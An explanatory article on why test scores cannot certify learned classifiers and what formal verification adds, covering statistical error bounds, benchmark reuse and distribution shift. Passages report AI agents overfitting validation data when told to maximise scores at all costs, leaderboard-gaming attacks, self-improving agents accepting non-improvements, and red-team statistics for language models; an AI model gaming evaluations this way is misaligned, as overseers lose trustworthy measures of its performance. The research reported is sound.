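# Why a test score cannot certify a learned classifier, and what verification adds

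## What is the difference between testing a classifier and verifying it?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts messages into wanted and unwanted. A car's vision software sorts pictures of road signs into stop signs, speed limits and a few dozen other classes. Programmers can write some classifiers by hand as lists of rules, but for pictures, speech and other messy inputs they use machine learning. People collect examples and attach the correct class, called the label, to each one. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters of a general-purpose formula until its outputs agree with most of the labels. The formula may be a neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic units, or a large collection of decision trees.

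Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, followed this routine on a small scale. Lateral spreading is the sideways slide of the ground towards a river bank or other open edge when an earthquake liquefies the soil. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. Each site has four numbers (groundwater depth, distance to the nearest open edge, slope, and peak ground acceleration, a measure of the shaking) and a label for whether the ground moved more than 0.3 metres. Kumar trained a set of 100 decision trees on 5,832 of the sites and held back the other 1,459.

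The sites kept back are the test set. They are needed because a formula with enough parameters can reproduce the labels of its training examples and still do badly on new ones. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier gets right, which here was 82.5%, or about 1,200 of the 1,459 sites. A program that always answered "no spreading" would score around 58%, because about that share of all the sites did not spread. The 82.5% is an estimate of how often the classifier will be right on further sites of the same kind, and statistical methods can be used to calculate how reliable that estimate is.

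### Single inputs and all inputs

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot pointed out that engineers usually both test and verify a system to make it reliable, but that machine learning had relied mainly on testing. They define testing as running the system in several conditions and watching for defects, and verification as giving "a compelling argument" that the system will behave properly across a wide variety of situations. In later research, the argument is usually a computer-generated mathematical proof, and the situations are a precisely defined set of inputs. From here on, "verification" has this narrower sense.

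Testing shows whether a classifier is right on the particular inputs tried, while verification proves a statement about every input in a set, including those nobody has tried. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, describes this as a contrast between "exists" claims and "forall" claims. One failed test refutes a claim about every input in a set, but passed tests cannot establish it unless they cover the whole set.

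For example, engineers do not expect lateral spreading where the groundwater is deep, so Kumar wrote a rule that his earthquake classifier must not predict spreading for any input with groundwater deeper than 5 metres. He translated all 100 of the classifier's trees into one logical formula and gave a solver the opposite statement, that the classifier predicts spreading for at least one such input. If the solver had shown that this was impossible, it would have proved the rule for the whole range of inputs. Instead, within a second it found an input with groundwater at 5.001 metres for which the classifier predicted a 52% probability of spreading.

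The classifier also broke three other rules. In one case, raising the shaking from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowered the predicted risk. Another rule concerned flat ground, far from any open edge, under weak shaking. The training data held only one such site, so a fault there could hardly show up in an accuracy figure. When Kumar retrained the trees so that stronger shaking could never reduce the predicted risk, accuracy on the test set fell to 69.3%, but the solver proved that the new classifier followed that rule for every input, a guarantee the old one lacked.

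Goodfellow and Papernot point out that a tester who finds *n* inputs that cause failure knows only that at least *n* such inputs exist, whereas someone responsible for security needs a reason to believe that *at most* a certain number exist.

The point is older than machine learning. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed every possible multiplication to be correct. Dijkstra's corollary, now a proverb among programmers, appears in its shortest form in *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970), the report of a NATO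 conference held in Rome in October 1969: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

Taken literally, the remark is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with a finite set of inputs can be proved correct by trying every one. The number of possible digital images of a given size is also finite, but far too large to try them all. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of a standard collection of handwritten digits, can take 256⁷⁸⁴ different forms, a number with 1,889 digits.

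Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. Verifiers for classifiers do the same by working from the trained parameters, whereas a tester only needs to be able to run the classifier.

### Natural inputs and hostile ones

Anyone who makes a claim about a classifier, by test or by proof, must also say which inputs the claim covers. Goodfellow and Papernot treated this as a separate choice. The claim may cover only naturally occurring inputs, in the proportions in which they occur, or any input an attacker could send. The narrower scope is acceptable in ordinary software, where, they noted, many compilers have undefined behaviour on some inputs.

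Adversarial examples made the wider scope pressing for classifiers. These are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier err. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) produced some for a network trained on German road signs. They started with a picture of a stop sign that the network recognised with full confidence. After about 20 minutes of computation, they had a slightly altered version that the network labelled as a speed limit of 30. It took only seconds to alter a speed limit sign of 80 so that the network labelled it as 30, with a confidence of 0.99.

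Real attackers often use cruder methods. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. To make them, attackers had mostly just cropped, masked or blurred images.

Crossing the two choices gives four combinations.

| | Inputs that occur naturally | Inputs that an attacker may choose |
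|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Accuracy on a test set, such as the 82.5% that Kumar measured on 1,459 sites | Accuracy on a test set after an attack program has altered the examples |
| **Verification** | A theorem that the error rate on new inputs from the same source is unlikely to exceed a stated limit | A proof that no alteration up to a stated size changes the class predicted for a given photograph |

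The theorem about error rates comes from statistical learning theory and counts as "verification" in a slightly loose sense. It gives a bound on the classifier's average error rate that holds with high probability, but it doesn't identify which inputs the classifier gets wrong. Goodfellow and Papernot included it as the counterpart of measuring test error, and added that such guarantees are often too conservative for engineers to use.

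They thought that testing on natural inputs was good enough for traditional applications, but security called for proofs about inputs that an attacker may choose. A classifier that correctly handles adversarial examples generated by one quick method may still misclassify those generated by a slower and more thorough one, and an attacker can use a method the testers left out. In 2017, the tools for such proofs barely existed.

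### What there is to prove

A proof needs an exact statement to prove, called the specification. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output. The verification problem is to decide whether every input that meets the input condition leads to an output that meets the output condition. An input that meets the input condition but leads to an output that violates the output condition is a counterexample, such as Kumar's site with groundwater at 5.001 metres.

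The specification that researchers have studied most for image classifiers is local robustness: the predicted class stays the same for all inputs within a given distance of one given input. Write x₀ for the given input and N(x) for the list of scores that the network computes for an input x, one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. If k is the class predicted for x₀, local robustness at distance ε requires that

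N(x)ₖ − N(x)ᵢ > 0 for every class i ≠ k and every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, so for an image the condition lets every pixel vary at once, each by at most ε. Even when ε is only one grey level, the neighbourhood of a 28-by-28 image contains up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴, because each pixel can stay the same or move one level up or down. The class k is the network's prediction for x₀, which may not be the true class.

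A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. For local robustness, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) sets out three possible answers: proved, refuted by a counterexample, or inconclusive. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property to be true. Neither soundness nor completeness is useful alone, because a program that always answers "inconclusive" is sound and one that approves everything is complete. In practice, a complete verifier may also take far longer than anyone is willing to wait.

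Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they can fail to certify a network that is safe. In *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), a steering network trained on mixed driving conditions passed its simulated drives through one town in fog and at night, but the verifier could not certify it for those conditions. (The network outputs a steering command rather than a class, but the same logic applies.) This result alone does not show whether the network would leave its lane under some disturbance that the drives never produced, or whether the verifier's estimates were too coarse to prove that it would not.

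For ordinary software, the specification often comes from the task itself. Dijkstra's circuit had to return the product of two numbers, and arithmetic defines the product for every pair. A sorting program must return the same items in order. Image classifiers, as Huang and colleagues observed, have no formal specification in this sense, because they should ideally agree with a human observer's judgement, and nobody has a formula for that. If somebody could define exactly which pixel values show a stop sign, a programmer could turn the definition into code, and there would be little reason to learn the classifier from examples.

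People instead verify some part of correct behaviour that they *can* write down. Local robustness relies on a human judgement about one picture and assumes that every picture close enough to it shows the same thing. Kumar's four rules come from soil mechanics, with thresholds fitted to Christchurch, and he warns that a classifier could satisfy all four and still be wrong in other ways. Keles would therefore drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they verified. This advice suits classifiers even better than software, because the gap between what can be proved and what people want is usually larger.

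### Verification up to 2017

Pulina and Tacchella introduced the first automated verifier for neural networks in 2010, according to *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), a survey that Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, they worked with a network of three hidden neurons, the units between input and output. The network predicted the position of an industrial robot arm's tip along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. They trained it on 141 simulated examples, all with positions between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and wanted to prove that its predictions would never leave that range.

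The network's typical error on examples left out of training was 0.024 metres, which Pulina and Tacchella said would count as very satisfactory. But their verifier found joint angles for which the prediction fell outside the safe range, and the tightest range they could prove was ±0.575 metres. For one set of angles, the network predicted 0.484 metres while the simulator gave 0.17, an error 13 times the typical one.

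This system proved limits on a network's numerical output for all permitted inputs. It did not involve classes. Goodfellow and Papernot later described its size correctly, but they also described it as proving that the output class stays constant in a neighbourhood. The method replaced each neuron's curve with a coarse approximation and refined it where necessary, but refinement was slow. On one query, making the approximation a hundred times finer raised the solver's time from 0.13 seconds to about 27 hours.

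Huang and colleagues handled much larger networks, up to an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only by making simplifying assumptions. Their tool altered the values inside the network in fixed steps, treated features of the image as independent of one another, and varied only selected units, such as 20,000 of the 3.2 million in one layer of the large classifier. A verdict of "safe" applied only to those alterations. Goodfellow and Papernot objected that the tool could miss an adversarial example that worked through an unselected unit.

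Reluplex, a solver published in 2017, needed no such selection. It exploited the simple form of the ReLU, a common type of unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Its designers had demonstrated it on networks with 300 ReLUs, while the handwritten-digit classifier in Huang and colleagues' experiments had 630,016 by their count.

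## What does a score on a test set prove?

When verifiers could handle only small networks, engineers had little choice but to rely on test scores. If several conditions hold, a test score supports a precise statement about how often the classifier errs on average. It does not show whether the classifier is correct on any particular input outside the test set.

### From a score to a bound

Suppose that inputs and their correct labels come from a fixed probability distribution, called the data distribution. Let p be the unknown probability that the classifier errs on an example drawn from it. To find out how large p could be, a tester draws n examples independently and counts k errors.

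The easiest case is a clean run, with k = 0. A classifier with error rate p gets through n independent examples without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean run would take a great deal of luck. Suppose the tester is willing to be fooled by luck 5% of the time. The largest error rate still compatible with the result then solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

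because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 examples without an error, the bound is 0.03%.

The 95% confidence describes how reliable the procedure is across test sets. Whatever the true error rate, at most one test set in twenty will produce a bound below it. The tester cannot tell whether the test set they used is one of these.

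When there are some errors, the same reasoning leads to the Clopper-Pearson bound, also called the exact bound. It is the value of p at which the probability of seeing k errors or fewer drops to 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n examples are errors. A computer solves this at once. For 100 errors in 10,000 examples, the answer is about 1.2%.

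Hoeffding's inequality gives a cruder bound that is easy to compute by hand. For any ε > 0, the probability that the true rate p exceeds the observed rate k/n by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 20 / (2n)), or 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 examples. With 100 errors, the upper bound on p is 2.2%. This bound is loose because the inequality has to hold for every p, including values near one half, where the number of errors varies most from one test set to the next. Error counts for good classifiers vary much less because their error rates are small.

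| Errors in 10,000 examples | Exact upper bound (95%) | Hoeffding upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 1.22% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 1.23% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 1.32% |
| 100 | 1.18% | 2.22% |

The bound on a classifier's error rate does not depend on the number of possible inputs. If a classifier makes no errors on ten thousand test examples, the bound is 0.03% whether each input is four numbers or hundreds of pixels. Kumar's earthquake classifier was wrong on about 255 of its 1,459 test sites, so the exact upper bound on its error rate is about 19%.

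Testers can also use the calculation to decide how many examples a test needs. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) does this for software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills, where the serious error is to pass someone under 18 as an adult. To show with confidence c that the error rate is below p, the software must classify N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p) examples without an error. At 95% confidence, that is about 60 under-age faces for a 5% miss rate, 600 for 0.5% and 1,500 for 0.2%.

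### Error rates and failing inputs

Testing can put an upper bound on a failure rate, as the table above shows. Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that security requires an upper bound, whereas testing "provides a lower bound on the failure rate of the system". Their claim about testing cannot be right as it stands. Their argument about a tester who finds *n* failing inputs concerns how many such inputs exist rather than the failure rate, and no random sample short of the whole input space can show that there are at most *n*.

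*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) distinguishes verification from reliability estimation. Verification checks whether the set of inputs on which a program fails is empty, while reliability estimation estimates the probability that an input met in use belongs to that set. A counterexample proves that the set is not empty, but it gives no information about the probability. In the paper's example, testers of an aircraft's terrain warning system have found a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain that makes the warning come too late. The fault is certain, but the certification authority still needs to know how often that combination occurs across the fleet.

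A failing input found by deliberate search does not even give a useful lower bound on the failure rate. For example, Huang and colleagues' altered stop sign may have practically no chance of appearing on a road.

For the worst case, though, Goodfellow and Papernot's conclusion still holds. If a classifier fails on one input in a billion, a random input will almost never expose the failure, but an attacker who knows one such input can send it every time. A low average error can also hide a classifier that fails on *every* input of some rare kind. An error bound of 0.03% allows this as long as that kind makes up less than 0.03% of cases. Kumar's rule about flat ground under weak shaking concerned such inputs.

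### When the bound holds

The derivation assumed that the examples were drawn independently. Real test sets often contain groups of near-duplicates, such as frames from one video or photographs of one patient, and a classifier that gets one member of a group right will probably get the others right too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the standard correction from survey statistics. If groups have m members on average and the outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, the tester divides the number of examples by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 10,000 examples are equivalent to roughly 2,900 independent ones. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modeling the dependence itself where the grouping is strong.

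The labels must also be correct. The tester counts disagreements between classifier and label, so if a share q of the labels is wrong, the true error rate can be higher than the disagreement rate by as much as q. A bound of 0.03% therefore means little unless fewer than about three labels in 10,000 are wrong, a demanding standard for labels that people assign by eye. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues note that when regulators tolerate a small percentage of failures, part of that allowance is for poor or unreasonably hard pictures in the test set, and nobody can tell from the percentage how large that part is.

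A test score also applies only if the inputs met in use come from the same distribution as the test set. Kumar's data came from one earthquake in Christchurch, so the 19% for his classifier covers further sites of that kind, not another city or earthquake. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) likewise warned that engineers had no method for testing an ordinary program in one environment and predicting its reliability in another. Kaur argues from logic alone that if all the failures lie in a region that is very rare in the test and very common in use, a test without failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Such differences between test and use are common in practice.

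The last condition is that nobody used the test set to choose the classifier. Developers can easily break it without noticing, though sometimes this is harmless. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set the age threshold *after* the test, just above the highest age that the software had estimated for any under-age face. This guarantees that the software passes, and they caution that it could make the software look more reliable than it is. Their formula still holds for independent examples. The software will miss more than a share p of under-age customers only if all N test estimates fell below the age that the estimates for a share p of such customers exceed, which again has probability (1 − p)ᴺ. This is because the developers could move only one threshold, by a rule they had fixed beforehand. The formula does not apply if developers can change the whole classifier after seeing its test errors.

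### Using the same test set many times

If 1,000 programs answered yes or no by tossing a fair coin, the best of them would score about 51.6% on a test set of 10,000 examples by luck alone. Anyone who reports only that score, with the bound for a single classifier, will be wrong almost every time.

The union bound gives a simple correction. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so to keep the total risk at 5% for m classifiers, the tester allows each one a risk of 0.05/m. Hoeffding's margin becomes √(ln(20m) / 2n). With n = 10,000 examples, this is 1.2 points for one classifier, 2.2 points for a thousand and 2.9 points for a million. The margin grows slowly because it depends on m only through its logarithm.

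However, the calculation requires the list of classifiers to be complete before the first test. Researchers look at one score and then decide what to build next, so the later classifiers depend on the test set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) shows how to repair the argument by limiting the feedback. An AI agent submits up to 50 models, learns after each one only whether it beat the best so far, and stops after seven improvements. With the training data and all random choices fixed, the seventh model to set a new best depends only on when the improvements came. There are about 14 million possible patterns of improvements, so there are at most 14 million candidates for the seventh model, and the union bound applies to all of them. With 5,000 examples, the margin (which here covers errors in both directions) grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement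 to 4.7 at the seventh.

The test set must be much larger if developers see exact scores and respond to them in the most damaging way possible. According to Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, its size must then grow like √k instead of log k to give accurate answers to k successive questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers. For a million questions, √k is 1,000, while ln k is about 14.

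Reusing test sets in ordinary research has done far less damage than this worst case. The best-known evidence comes from CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has more than a million in 1,000 classes. After researchers had tested classifiers on both for years, others built new test sets using the original methods. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on the new sets for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on those for ImageNet. According to the summary of these studies in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), most of the drop came from small differences between the old and new images, not from reuse, and the ranking of the classifiers stayed the same. A review of more than 100 machine-learning competitions on Kaggle also found little sign of severe overfitting to the test sets.

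Fregonara and colleagues then measured the effect of one kind of reuse. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer picks before training. The textbook method is to pick them with a separate validation set, but the published code for several well-known image classifiers uses the same images to pick settings and to report scores. The researchers trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random settings, picked the best one by validation score and the best one by test score, and compared the two on the test set. On CIFAR-10, choosing by the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on average, depending on the network design. Both methods picked the same setting in almost half of the runs, and the ranking of the eight designs did not change. On a small collection of sentence pairs, the inflation was larger, between 1.0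 and 1.6 points.

These figures cover a single random search over 30 settings, not a developer who studies the errors and adapts, or a field that does so for a decade. Still, inflation of 0.1 or 0.2 points is small compared with Hoeffding's margin of 1.2 points for 10,000 examples, and much smaller than the drops on the fresh test sets.

Bertran and colleagues suggest that reusing a test set does so little harm because successful methods are usually short lists of familiar choices, too short to hold much information about the quirks of a particular test set. They had AI agents develop models on eight datasets, compressed each winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and gave it to a fresh agent that had never had access to the validation data. The fresh agents largely matched the original performance. When the researchers instead gave agents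 the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation score at 38 of 102 checkpoints was more than 10% better than the score on data the agents had never touched. This advantage disappeared when fresh agents worked from the short prompts.

People can deliberately exploit a leaderboard with less access than that. Allouah and Duchi attacked copies of four public leaderboards for language models. Their program submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, recorded which submissions the leaderboard accepted as improvements, and combined those rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, the resulting system came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials, averaged over the four leaderboards. When it revealed every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten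 on every task, the figure was 95%. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often honest development has the same problem. Agents that improve themselves automatically may have it more often than people do. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) reports that several methods for such agents accepted changes that brought no real improvement, and some did so even with 10,000 evaluation examples.

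### Bounds from the training data

Labelled examples held out for a test set cannot be used to improve the classifier. Statistical learning theory offers bounds on the error rate that can be computed from the training examples instead. The reuse problem is extreme here, because the training algorithm chose the classifier for its fit to those examples. A union bound over every classifier the algorithm might have produced is too loose to be useful for a network with millions of parameters, and for a long time most bounds computed from the training examples of such networks were above 100%.

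Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, computed upper bounds on the error of 30 published ImageNet networks. Each bound adds to the training error a term that depends on how the training examples are spread over 200 regions of the input space. For ResNet-50, a widely used network with 25.6 million parameters, the training error was 13.1% and the test error 23.9%. The bound was 49.8% with randomly placed regions and 39.6% with regions fitted to a separate set of images. A test error of 23.9% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images gives a Hoeffding bound of 24.4%, ignoring any tuning developers may have done on those images.

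Than and Phan's bounds are also poor guides to which network is better. With randomly placed regions, the bound adds 36.7 points to every network's training error, so it ranks networks by training error alone. The network with the lowest bound, 40.1%, had a test error of 20.3%, while the one with the lowest test error, 11.8%, had a bound of 42.2%.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, give a bound closer to the true error. They train five extra copies of the network, leaving a different fifth of the training data out of each. They build a simple classifier on each copy's internal representation of the images and test it on the fifth left out. They also bound how often the simple classifier disagrees with the copy, and how often the copy disagrees with the final network on unlabelled images. The final network can err only if the simple classifier errs or one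 of these disagreements occurs, so its error rate is at most the sum of the three rates. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was 4.3% and the bound was 12.4%. With 100 classes instead of ten, the figures were 19.4% and 44.6%.

Even this method relies on examples that each copy has not seen, so it is similar to the ordinary test. Where labels are available, the ordinary test does better. For example, 4.3% errors on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 give an exact upper bound on the error rate below 4.7%. Goodfellow and Papernot's complaint that such guarantees are too conservative for engineers is somewhat less valid than it was in 2017, but a developer who can spare a few thousand labelled examples still has little practical reason to prefer these guarantees to an ordinary test.

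### Rates too small to measure

The rule of three also limits what testing can achieve. To show at 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, and to show that it is below one in a billion, the tester needs about three billion.

Engineers do ask for such rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

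In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long a test would last, on average, before the first failure of a system that fails this rarely. They assumed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours.

| Copies running in parallel | Expected time to the first failure |
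|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is too few to estimate the rate well. A test that demonstrates the rate at 95% confidence by running without failures would take three times as long as the table shows.

Butler and Finelli also considered systems that testers can run faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day in service and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the test would take only 1.3 years. Testing at that speed would save no time for flight controls, which already process ten or more inputs a second. A computer running a classifier on 1,000 images a second would get through three billion in 35 days, but as Butler and Finelli pointed out, somebody must also determine whether each answer is correct. One person labelling an image every second without a break would need 95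 years to label them all.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't help much either. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the first repairs to a program cut its failure rate quickly, but later faults were rarer and took longer to find. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. A repair can also introduce a new fault. This is a greater worry for a learned classifier, because retraining may change every parameter, and failure-free runs of the old classifier prove nothing about the new one.

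Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit using Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run another t hours without one is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, unless the observer has good grounds for confidence from the start. Proofs about parts of the input space can provide some of those grounds and reduce the sampling needed.

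### What a clean red-team result proves

The same arithmetic applies to safety tests of language models. In red-teaming, people or programs try to provoke a model into harmful output, and each attempt either succeeds or fails. Developers often cite a run without harmful output as evidence of safety. Kaur calculated in July 2026 that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public collection AdvBench, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of the eight collections Kaur examined, the bound is 0.14%, or one in 701.

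A model can easily pass a test even if its harm rate is higher than its developer would accept. If it produces harm on one prompt in a thousand, it has a 59% chance of producing none on a test of 520 prompts and a 12% chance on a test of 2,100. To reduce the chance of passing such a model to 5%, testers need 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, about 3,000 for 0.1%, about 30,000 for 0.01% and 299,572 for 0.001%.

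Kaur does not conclude that clean results are worthless. Suppose the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and both seem equally likely before the test. A clean run on 520 prompts makes the lower rate about 14 times as likely as the higher one, which is substantial evidence. If the choice is instead between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean run makes the lower rate only about 1.3 times as likely, so the tester has learned very little.

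All this depends on what counts as one trial. In Kaur's analysis, an expert who sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the previous answer has carried out one trial, not a hundred. Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2 shows how the unit can become unclear. Of 328 prompts, four led to an answer that the evaluators judged more harmful than a fixed refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But the evaluators sampled five answers to each prompt, and the report did not state how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per answer, which matters because users receive individual answers.

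As with any test set, the bound covers only prompts like those in the collection, and attackers choose their own prompts. Where a single harmful answer could be catastrophic, even a rate of one in 100,000 may be too high, yet at that rate a test of 100,000 prompts would produce no harmful answers 37% of the time. For harms that rare, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging their collections of prompts and look for a different kind of evidence.

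## Why can a classifier pass its test and fail in use?

A classifier can pass a properly run test and still fail in ordinary use, even when nobody is trying to fool it. The bound that a test score supports no longer holds if the inputs change. Even if they don't, the score is an average, so the classifier may do much worse on some cases than on others.

### Changed inputs

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and older classifiers lost accuracy on both. They tried hard to avoid any distribution shift. For ImageNet, they collected pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site the original team had used, chose ones uploaded in a similar period, and paid crowd workers to check them under the original instructions. The classifier that did best on the old images still fell from 82.9% accuracy to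 72.2% on 10,000 new ones.

To find the cause, they split the increase in error into three parts. Write E for an error rate measured on a test set and L for the true error rate on the distribution behind it. Then

E_new − E_old = (L_old − E_old) + (L_new − L_old) + (E_new − L_new).

The last term, luck in drawing the new images, is unlikely to exceed one percentage point with 10,000 images. The first term reflects years of tuning on the old images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, whereas such tuning should have made later classifiers' gains on new images smaller. That leaves the middle term, a difference between the two distributions. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the classifiers scored almost exactly as they had on the old ones.

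Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later explained much of this difference. Both image sets came with a measure of how often people agreed that a picture showed its class. The measurements were noisy, so the new pictures seemed easier to recognise than they were. Correcting for the noise left only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. A careful team that set out to copy a distribution had missed it by enough to lower classifiers' accuracy by about eight points. Stronger networks lose less accuracy, but they still lose some. A comparison in *DINOv3* (2025) lists a 22-billion-parameter network at 89.5% on the old images and 83.2% on the new.

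Hospitals do not try to hold the distribution fixed. Google has developed an AI system that gives each mammogram (a breast X-ray) a score for cancer and recommends recalling the woman for further examination if the score exceeds a threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) first reports a test on stored mammograms of 115,973 women, most of them from 2015 and 2016. The system detected 54.1% of the cancers found within 39 months, while the first human reader detected 43.7%. It would have recalled 6.5% of the women, compared with 5.5% for the first reader.

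From late 2023 the system also ran at two London screening services, without influencing anyone's care. With thresholds chosen from the older data, it would have recalled 11.3% of the women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Yet the AUC was 0.98 in both studies. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Because it depends only on the order of the scores, it stays the same if all the scores rise together, but a fixed threshold then flags many more women.

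Kelly and colleagues attribute the problem to changes over an eight-year gap, including newer X-ray machines, different habits among the human readers and a different mix of cases. After two weeks they adjusted the thresholds, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A test set of recent images from the machines in use would have revealed the problem beforehand.

Some shifts do less harm. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict patients' risks. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, found lower performance on outside data in all six, but the size of the drop varied widely. One classifier's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1% at other hospitals. The share of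 healthy patients that another classifier cleared fell from 94% to 70% when researchers tried it on older accident patients.

A model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed even worse when it moved to new hospitals. It comes from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled independent results from 11 sites and found an AUC of 0.65. The lowest AUC at any hospital was 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin.

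Epic's second version lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems that had done so. Epic had also changed the algorithm, so the improvement may not come from local data alone. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37, so no central test set could have supplied the right threshold for both.

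### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in both the training data and the test set, but not elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous, so ink predicted cancer in the archived images. On a test set from the same archive, a classifier that uses the ink may well outscore one that doesn't. In use, the classifier is supposed to help with the diagnosis before a doctor has marked the lesion, so it can't rely on the ink.

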